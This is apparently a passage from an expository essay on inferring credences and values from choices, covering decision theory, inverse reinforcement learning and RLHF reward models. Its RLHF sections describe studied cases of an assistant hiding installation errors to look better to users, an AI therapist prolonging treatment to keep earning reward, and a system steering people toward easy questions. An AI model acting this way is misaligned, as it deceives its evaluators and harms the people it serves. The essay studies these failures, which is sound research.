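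Another remedy, based on a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, is to ask about imaginary situations. Suppose we ask Mr Smith to imagine that his wife's chance of survival is 0.5, and he says he would then trade £4 payable if she dies for £1 payable if she lives. A pound is therefore worth four times as much to him if she lives as if she dies. Since he swaps pounds one for one in his real bets, he must think her death four times as likely as her survival, which makes his credence in survival 0.2.

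This method works, but it uses more than Mr Smith's choices, because nobody can set his wife's chances to 0.5 and watch what he does. Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. That removes much of the reason for using bets, which was to find the beliefs people act on without relying on what they say. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, by Baccelli, rejects the view, held by many theorists, that choices can tell values and credences apart only if the agent can influence the event, for example if Mr Smith could pay for better care.

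Financial traders deliberately use the same ambiguity. Suppose an investor has a credence of 0.2 in a market crash, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her after a crash as without one. Multiplying each credence by the value of a pound gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a crash and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for no crash, so she will pay for insurance as if the chance of a crash were 1 in 3 and a pound were always worth the same. Traders price assets with these adjusted probabilities because they simplify the calculations, and can do so safely because they know the probabilities aren't forecasts.

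### Trading probability against desirability

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives each event the credence-weighted average value of its cases, doesn't need Savage's contrived acts. But an agent's preferences determine its credences even less fully in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying Jeffrey's axioms always fit some pair of probability and desirability functions, and usually they fit many such pairs. The probability functions in these pairs can even rank the likelihood of two events differently.

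To see how, let P(E) be the probability of an event, V(E) its desirability and Q(E) the product of the two. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The same is true of Q, because of Jeffrey's averaging rule. Any weighted sum of P and Q therefore also adds up correctly, and we can use two such sums to define a new pair:

P′(E) = P(E) × (cV(E) + d)

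V′(E) = (aV(E) + b) / (cV(E) + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d must satisfy three conditions. ad − bc must be positive, so that the ranking of events stays the same. cV(E) + d must be positive for every event E the agent considers possible, so that no probability is negative. cV + d must equal 1 when V is the desirability of the agent's situation as a whole, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability change. If c is not 0, the new probabilities depend partly on the old desirabilities.

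The online article *Probability is real and value is complex*, which credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant, uses the example of a traveller at a fork in the road. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right to bandit country. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right to a pleasant village. The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely and hasn't yet chosen a path, so each destination has a probability of 0.25. If we set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, we get the following numbers.

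| Event | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right, bandit country | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| **Going left** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0.5625** | **0.22** |
| **Going right** | **0.5** | **−0.25** | **0.4375** | **−0.29** |

The traveller should go left on either set of numbers, even though the golden city and bandit country are equally likely in the original description and the city is three times as likely as bandit country in the new one.

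Some people take this to show that probability is partly a matter of caring. On this view, saying that an agent gives a possible world a high probability partly means that the agent gives that world a lot of weight in decisions, and there is no further fact about how much of that weight is belief.

One commenter on the article objected that if we start with only preferences and split the numbers that represent them into two parts, we have no reason to call one part "probability". Another preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on coherent belief before he considered preferences. A third noticed that in the new description the traveller's choice becomes evidence about the world, even though nothing in the story connects his choice to the geography. The probability that he is in the world with the golden city is 0.375/0.5625,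 or about 0.67, if he goes left, and about 0.29 if he goes right. The article's author agreed that this was strange but thought it followed from Jeffrey's axioms, and that axioms that rule it out, such as Savage's, do so by "cheating".

The objectors seem to have the stronger argument. The transformation shows that preferences of this kind can't establish what an agent believes, but the agent may have beliefs that don't depend on those preferences. If the traveller has good evidence that his choice is unrelated to which world he is in, that is a reason to say his credences are P and not P′.

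James Joyce thinks it unreasonable to expect preferences alone to determine credences, and suggests adding judgements about which events are more likely. One such judgement can be enough. If the traveller judges that he is exactly as likely to reach the golden city as bandit country, the factor cV + d must be the same at V = 1 and V = −1, so c must be 0 and his credences are fixed. Preferences alone can also fix credences if there is no limit to how good or bad events can be, because cV + d would then be negative somewhere unless c were 0. Richard Bradley gets the same result by adding preferences about conditional statements. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* includes a suggestion to accept the spread of possible probabilities and treat it as a form of imprecision built into Jeffrey's theory.

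### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to make a machine learn what people want by watching them. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how people trade off factors such as distance, traffic, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Unlike a program that only imitates people, one that has learned what they value can work out a new route when the roads change.

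Suppose a woman can go straight from home to work, which is worth 3 to her, or walk to a bakery first. The walk is worth −1 to her, and the pastry she eats before going on to work is worth 5, so this route is worth 4 in total. Researchers usually assume, as in one version of the off-switch game, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities then equals the difference in the options' total values, on a suitable scale. If she goes by the bakery on 73 per cent of mornings, the ratio is 0.73/0.27 and its logarithm is about 1, the difference between 4 and 3.

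Her choices reveal this difference between the totals, but not how each total divides between the present step and later ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much is missing with a simple count. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. An agent's policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined. If the agent's discount factor and its beliefs about where each action leads are also unknown, there are 401 unknowns and still only 30 numbers.

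We can write the missing numbers as a function h, which assigns any value we like to each state. The following reward function then leads to the same behaviour as the original reward r:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ P(s′ given s and a) × h(s′) − h(s)

Here s is the present state, a the action, s′ a possible next state and β the discount factor. The formula adds the expected, discounted h of the next state and subtracts the h of the present one. An agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering, so the extra terms cancel along every route, apart from a fixed amount for the starting point. Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. They wanted to give a learner helpful hints without changing what it should ultimately do.

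In the bakery example, let h be 6 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home straight to work | 3 | 3 |
| Walk from home towards the bakery | −1 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Pastry, then work | 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| **Total by way of the bakery** | **4** | **4** |

With the original rewards, she puts up with the walk for the sake of the pastry, while with the shaped rewards, she loves the walk and slightly dislikes the pastry. We could not tell the two sets of rewards apart from any record of her mornings, however long. But suppose the council reroutes the path so that it leads to work without passing the bakery. The walk is then worth −1 with the original rewards, so she should go straight to work, but it is worth 5 with the shaped rewards, so she should still take the path.

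A reward function can fit someone's past behaviour perfectly and still be useless for predicting what they will do, or would want, after something changes. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. One can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function explains everything the person does, but only by assuming that they want to do whatever they tend to do.

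### Wanting to lose at chess

The agents discussed so far have been fairly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't know how rational an agent is. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. We observe only the resulting policy, p(R), and want to work out R.

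When a bad chess player loses his queen, we would say that he wants to win and overlooked a threat. But other combinations of reward and planner fit his moves equally well.

| Interpretation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Winning is good | Looks a few moves ahead and overlooks threats |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for each move he in fact makes, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward |
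| Anti-greedy | −1 for each move he in fact makes, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | Losing is good | Works against his own goal, and overlooks the same threats |

Under the greedy interpretation, the agent is perfectly rational, since every move gets him exactly what he wants. The reversed interpretation flips the sign of both the planner and the reward function, so it predicts the same moves. For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the agent's moves don't rule out any reward function.

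Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the man's moves contain enough information to reproduce them, so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of the moves alone. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy interpretations add only a line or two of code to that description, so they are close to the simplest possible. The reversed interpretation adds only two minus signs to the ordinary one, so the two are about equally simple.

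The ordinary interpretation is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones, though this is a conjecture, not part of the proof. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible account of human error has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's judgement of what is rational may change after a discussion. None of this information is in the behaviour itself. The comparison also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the ordinary interpretation is very short, but that would only move the assumption into the language.

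Suppose a machine has to act for someone about whose rewards it knows nothing. Its regret is how much less reward it obtains than the best policy would have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for every policy π:

largest regret of π under any reward function ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any reward function

For example, suppose there are two buttons, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. A machine that presses the left button may get −1 when it could have had 1, a regret of 2, which is the worst possible. If it tosses a coin to choose, its worst case is an average reward of 0 when it could have had 1. That regret of 1 is half the worst possible, and no policy can guarantee less.

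The bound describes the worst case over every conceivable reward function, most of which nobody expects a chess player to have. Relying on simplicity doesn't give a program grounds to ignore the strange ones. More data wouldn't help, since the bound holds even if the program can predict everything the person will do.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. If the chess player groans when he loses his queen, we conclude that he didn't mean to lose it. That follows only if we assume he groans out of regret and not because he enjoys groaning. We need similar assumptions to learn from what people say when they compare two options, or from the probabilities that a person or a language model states.

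### Assumptions that make inference possible

Some of these assumptions are reasonable enough to be useful. In the bakery example, we could wait until the council reroutes the path. If the woman then goes straight to work, she didn't love the walk. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent has the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, its behaviour in both determines the reward up to a constant. The environments are different enough if only a constant shaping term would leave behaviour unchanged in both. Observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough. When the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

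The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally except for a known amount of randomness, and that the observer knows the discount factors and the true transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent knows those probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Suppose the woman hasn't heard that the path has changed and sets off for the bakery as usual. An observer using this method would conclude that she likes the walk, when her choice came from a false belief about the path.

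Inferring values from choices can also go wrong if people discount the future differently than the model assumes. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, which uses a constant discount factor. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 they get from going home.

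An observer who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that this person likes owning gym memberships. Knowing how the person discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward function to identify that function's optimal policy.

Economists often have data from only one environment, so they instead assume they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader may buy the next episode because she expects to enjoy it or because she wants to reach later ones. Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up the story is worth exactly zero, which let them separate the two motives and predict how readers would respond to different prices. If the assumption is false,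 perhaps because readers hate leaving a story unfinished, the model could still match every purchase in the data but mispredict what readers would buy at new prices.

Researchers can also assume an agent's values and infer its beliefs. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust mention, Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves. They assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so a player's choice of where to serve at each score is evidence of how she thinks each direction affects her chance of winning. If she keeps serving to the side where she wins fewer points, the researchers can attribute that to a false belief.

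Tennis suits this method well because the rules define winning and professionals badly want to win, but Anderson and colleagues still had to restrict the form the players' beliefs could take. A player saving her energy for a later game, or protecting a sore shoulder, would also appear to have odd beliefs about her serve.

In ordinary life, we usually know neither what people want nor what they believe. If someone walks past a café to a noodle bar, finds it closed and goes back to the café, the better explanation is that he wanted noodles and didn't know the bar was closed. But if we assume that he knew, we have to say that he enjoys walking. Owain Evans and colleagues built this kind of reasoning into a program in 2015. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting.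 Programs that treat every mistake as random noise tend to go wrong when someone repeats a mistake, because the repetition looks like a preference.

However, the designers must list the possible mistakes in advance and say how likely each one is. If a person makes a mistake that isn't on the list, they will again seem to want whatever it leads to.

In 2018, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues made the less specific assumption that people act sensibly given their beliefs about how their actions work, but that these beliefs may be wrong. Their method first estimates someone's beliefs from tasks in which the goal is known, as in the tennis study, and then uses them to infer the person's goal in a task where it isn't known. For example, a new pilot in a flight simulator may keep overshooting the runway because she expects the aircraft to slow down faster than it does. If we have seen her make this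 mistake when told where to land, we can later allow for it when inferring which runway she is aiming for. This works only if she has the same false belief in both tasks. If she has learned from her earlier landings, the method will correct for an error she no longer makes and pick the wrong runway.

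## How do learned reward functions differ from idealised preferences?

Developers of language models usually learn what people want by asking them for comparisons, rather than by inferring it from their everyday behaviour. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two short video clips of a robot, and says which is better. The developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons, then train the system to score well on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have used RLHF or variants of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*).

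Several steps separate the trained system from what a person would want on reflection. Each step can introduce errors about what is valuable, what is true, or both.

| Step | What can go wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| From what she would want on reflection to what she says she wants | She is misinformed, or her desires would not survive reflection | belief, value or both |
| From what she says she wants to the comparisons she gives | She misjudges what an answer contains or what it will lead to | belief, plus careless slips |
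| From her comparisons to the reward model | The model records her expectations as values, or blends her values with other people's | value, often because of a belief |
| From the reward model to the trained system | Training finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, or the system acquires another goal or a false picture of the world | value, belief or both |

Suppose someone says she prefers an assistant that praises all her work. She may wrongly believe the praise is accurate, in which case better information would change her preference. But if she knows it is empty and wants it anyway, any mistake is in her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls satisfying people's informed preferences a partial solution, because it doesn't help when an addictive or oppressive environment has changed what someone wants.

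### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the reward model's score for option A. As in the bakery example, people choose the higher-scoring option more reliably when the gap between the two scores is larger. They choose it with probability 0.95 when the gap is 3, and choose either option with probability 0.5 when the scores are equal. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

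For a clip with several steps, R is usually the sum of the steps' rewards, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns each loss into a gain of 1, and the formula predicts the same choices. But the robot now does best by never reaching the goal. Giving every task the same length removes this problem, since the constant then adds the same amount to every plan.

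### Is the choice about the clip or what comes next?

Partial return counts only what happens during a clip, but people also think about what will happen afterwards. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

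Knox and colleagues proposed scoring a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call the corresponding score the cumulative advantage, and propose a third score, the bootstrapped return:

Partial return: Σ r(s, a)

Cumulative advantage: Σ [Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)]

Bootstrapped return: Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

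Each sum runs over the steps of the clip. V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first. V(last state) is the reward the person expects to follow the clip, whether or not she is right.

A simplified version of Marklund and Van Roy's example illustrates the difference. A robot is in the second of seven cells in a row. The seventh cell holds treasure, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to the edge. Clip B shows it taking two steps right. Some people wrongly believe that the row wraps round, so that a robot leaving at the left edge reappears at the treasure.

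| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, whatever the person believes | −1 | −2 | A |
| Advantage, if she thinks the row wraps round | 0 | −3 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks the row wraps round | −2 | −5 | A |
| Advantage, if she thinks it doesn't | −2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks it doesn't | −7 | −5 | B |

Someone who thinks the row wraps around believes clip A ends one step from the treasure, which gives it a bootstrapped return of −1 − 1 = −2. The clip actually ends six steps away, so the return is −1 − 6 = −7 for someone who knows the row doesn't wrap.

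Both clips start in the same cell, so the difference in advantage between them equals the difference in bootstrapped return. The two measures therefore predict the same choice here, but a learning program infers different goals for the person depending on which measure it uses.

Suppose the program correctly models the row as not wrapping round, and the person keeps choosing clips that end at the left edge. A program that assumes partial return will infer that she likes the robot to go there. So will one that assumes advantage, because it treats her beliefs about the row as correct. A program that assumes bootstrapped return fits one function for reward and another for her expectations, so it can attribute her preference for the left edge to her expectations. Clips that end in the same cell are especially useful for separating the two, because her expectations about the future are the same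 for both clips and cancel out. Her choice then depends only on the rewards within the clips.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the grid wrapped round. The program recovered the same reward function from both, though it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the clips in each pair ended in the same place.

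The simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed, but real people may not. The table below gives Marklund and Van Roy's answers on whether a program with unlimited data recovers the goals of a person with false beliefs about how the environment works.

| How she actually chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
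| By partial return | yes | no | yes |
| By advantage | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is therefore the safest of the three assumptions, but it doesn't help if people judge actions by how close they come to what they mistakenly believe is the best action. If their beliefs were correct, all three answers in the middle row would be yes.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery van in a grid. The advantage model assigned people's actual choices a typical probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the partial return model and 0.50 for guessing. People seem to consider more than the reward within the clip, though neither model predicts individual choices very well. The participants had learned the task's rules and rewards beforehand, so we can learn little from the study about people whose beliefs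 are badly wrong.

### When means become ends

If people choose by bootstrapped return and developers assume partial return, the reward model will assign reward to things that people value only as means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that infers she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

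In one common set-up, people compare single steps from the same state. If these comparisons link all the states together, the fitted reward provably equals the person's estimate of future reward plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and expected future reward.

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this can be disastrous, even though it rewards an agent for making progress. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state. But it can also stay at the instrumental goal, like a prospector who keeps digging and never picks up the gold.

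They define the degree of conflation, β, by:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here, "value" means the future reward expected from a state, measured relative to the average. This definition leaves out the scale and zero point of the learned reward, which don't affect the best policy.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average (100 in the common state and one in each of the others) and yields 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8.

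| Degree of conflation | Learned reward at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step from cycling | Best policy by the learned reward | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | cycle | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | cycle | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | stay at the instrumental goal | −1 |

The switch comes at a degree of conflation of about 0.06. Above that, the agent maximises the learned reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever, which gives it a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest of any policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens at any degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

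Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but its extra rewards cancel out, so an agent can't gain by lingering. The learned reward in this example rewards the agent again at every step it stays.

In 2018, researchers used learned rewards to train agents to play Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but trained agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions such as constant handwashing. Human therapists ask these patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. If the reward model rewards the one-minute exercises for their own sake, the AI may repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

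The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward models are exact mixtures of reward and value. A company would also notice and correct a therapist that never moved past one minute, although the system might then get stuck on some other means. The danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step towards it is easy to repeat. Even a nearly correct reward model can then produce a very bad policy.

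### When evaluators see only part of the work

People who compare clips at least see what happened in them. An AI that writes software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight, so its evaluators also have to guess what it did. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as B, a probability distribution over everything that might have happened given what the evaluator saw. Her choices then depend on:

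apparent return = Σ B(history given what she saw) × return of that history

In the main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, failure is worth −5, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A successful installation produces a message. If the user sees no message, she has a credence of 0.8 that the assistant did nothing and 0.2 that it hid a failure, so she estimates the expected value as 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

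| What the assistant does | True expected value | How it looks to the user on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and shows errors | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1 |

The assistant should leave the computer alone, but hiding errors looks best to the user. Lang and colleagues prove that when each history always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest apparent return. In this example, the user's values are correct and the reward model matches her choices perfectly. She is wrong only about what silence means. If she knew that the assistant always hid its failures, she would value silence at −5, and hiding errors would look no better than it is.

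Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy accepts a worse result to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the screen with long logs. They show that whenever RLHF produces a suboptimal policy under these conditions, that policy has at least one of the two faults.

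A possible remedy is to work out what evaluators believe and interpret their feedback accordingly. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who know about this mistake can treat the praise as praise for grasping. Lang and Forré develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They assume that a person's rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she cares about it.

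In a simplified version of their example about computer code, an evaluator values working code at 3 and a security vulnerability at −10. She rates three programs that all work.

| Program | Vulnerability | Does she notice it? | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | 3 |
| 2 | yes | no | 3 |
| 3 | yes | yes | −7 |

From the first two programs alone, a standard method would infer that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities. A method that accounts for the one she missed would infer only that her ratings don't show whether she minds. With the third program added, the method that models her beliefs puts the value of a vulnerability at −10. The standard method has to fit ratings of both 3 and −7 for vulnerable programs, and its best fit is −5. The evaluator's mistake about program 2 doesn't distort the −10 estimate, because the developers know she missed the flaw.

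Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. Feedback determines the person's return function if adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she sees can reproduce every combination that actually occurs. Otherwise, some ambiguity may remain unless developers know more about her values.

Finding out what evaluators believe is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest that developers could do without an exact account if they had a model rich enough to represent the evaluator's concepts and beliefs. They hope to build this model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea. Developers would need the model most when the evaluator doesn't understand the work, and it would also be hardest to get right in those cases.

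### Pooling people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that this amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its position in people's rankings.

Suppose people compare a blunt, a tactful and an evasive answer to a question about their work. Sixty per cent rank them blunt, tactful, evasive, and the other 40 per cent rank them tactful, evasive, blunt.

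| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% against tactful, 60% against evasive | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% against blunt, 100% against evasive | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% against blunt, 0% against tactful | 20% |

If developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the reward model ranks the tactful answer highest, although people prefer the blunt one to it by 60 to 40. Without the evasive answer, the blunt one would rank highest. The reward for bluntness therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

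Pooling also loses much of the information about how strongly people feel, because someone who already chooses an answer every time can't show a stronger preference by choosing it more often. Suppose 70 per cent of people value answer A at 2 more than answer B, and the other 30 per cent value B at 20 more than A, all on a common scale. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the minority practically never does. A wins about 62 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. Yet people value B more on average, by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.6.

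These are errors about value, because the fitted ranking may match neither the majority's preference nor the average strength of feeling. Combining people's preferences can also go wrong when they disagree about facts. The usual argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It implies that if everyone's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem assumes that people have the same beliefs. If two people both want to take a dispute to court because each expects to win, their agreement is a poor reason to think that a trial would be good for them.

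Even a fair count of labellers' judgements may be the wrong basis for a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most labellers don't recognise certain insults, a system trained on their majority view of what is harmful will keep producing them. They suggest giving more weight, or in some cases a veto, to the people the harm would affect. This seems reasonable for harm, since those people often know more about it, but somebody still has to decide who they are.

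### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI shouldn't aim at people's preferences even if it could learn them perfectly. In their view, a person's preferences come from her values and reasons, and a record of what she chose leaves out why. Without the reasons, an AI can't easily tell what she would want in a new situation.

They also doubt that a reward function can represent all of a person's values. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap between these options, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and a single reward function can't represent such a gap.

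Comparisons also apply only to a particular context. Someone who compares two solutions to a maths problem is judging which is the better solution, not which would make her life better. One could train a system with a different reward function for each kind of request, but a system that maximised its total reward would then have a reason to influence the requests. If it received a reward of 9 for easy questions and 5 for hard ones, it could get more reward by persuading people to ask easy questions.

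Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should admit when it doesn't know what someone values, help her think through a hard choice without making it for her, and refuse to help her harm others. They accept that reward learning suits narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort.

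The best defence of preference learning is that developers can use comparisons to learn the target of alignment without treating preferences as that target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers often ask people which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so the comparisons are already evidence about a standard. Developers could also ask which answer a good assistant would give, and fit a reward model to the replies with the same formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend training assistants on human judgements of this kind.

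Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, a person's choices between short clips determine her preferences over entire futures, even if her beliefs about those futures are false. The first assumption is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and the second is that some reward function represents her preferences over futures. The theorem is a good answer to the worry that false beliefs make comparisons useless, but not to the objection about incomparable values, because a person who can't rank democracy against security violates the second assumption.

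The critique therefore seems right about the target, but it is a much weaker objection to comparisons as a method. Changing the target would leave many of the other problems unsolved. For example, an evaluator who misses a security flaw will wrongly judge that a good assistant could have written the code, and people who disagree about bluntness will disagree about how blunt a good assistant should be.

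## Do language models have credences and preferences that work separately?

Developers train a language model to predict text and then to earn reward. They don't write a credence function or a utility function into it, and neither kind of training requires it to keep its beliefs separate from its preferences. Researchers can still test whether it behaves as if it had both beliefs and preferences, and whether one can change while the other stays the same.

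Some philosophers define belief and desire together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would get it if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Because each definition relies on the other, the same behaviour may fit many pairs of beliefs and desires, as with the donors Clara and Dan. Language models have an advantage as experimental subjects here, because a researcher can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, without the first answer influencing the second.

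### Does a stated probability act as a belief?

A model that gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of heart disease may only be producing a plausible number. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such numbers are related to the models' decisions. They gave Llama-4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying, and ran GPT-5 at both minimal and high levels of reasoning. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

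If the stated probability is the model's credence, it should reflect all the information the model has extracted about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30 per cent for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the condition in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 turn out to be ill (45 per cent) but only 12 of the 60 (20 per cent), the diagnoses contain information about who is ill that the stated probability leaves out.

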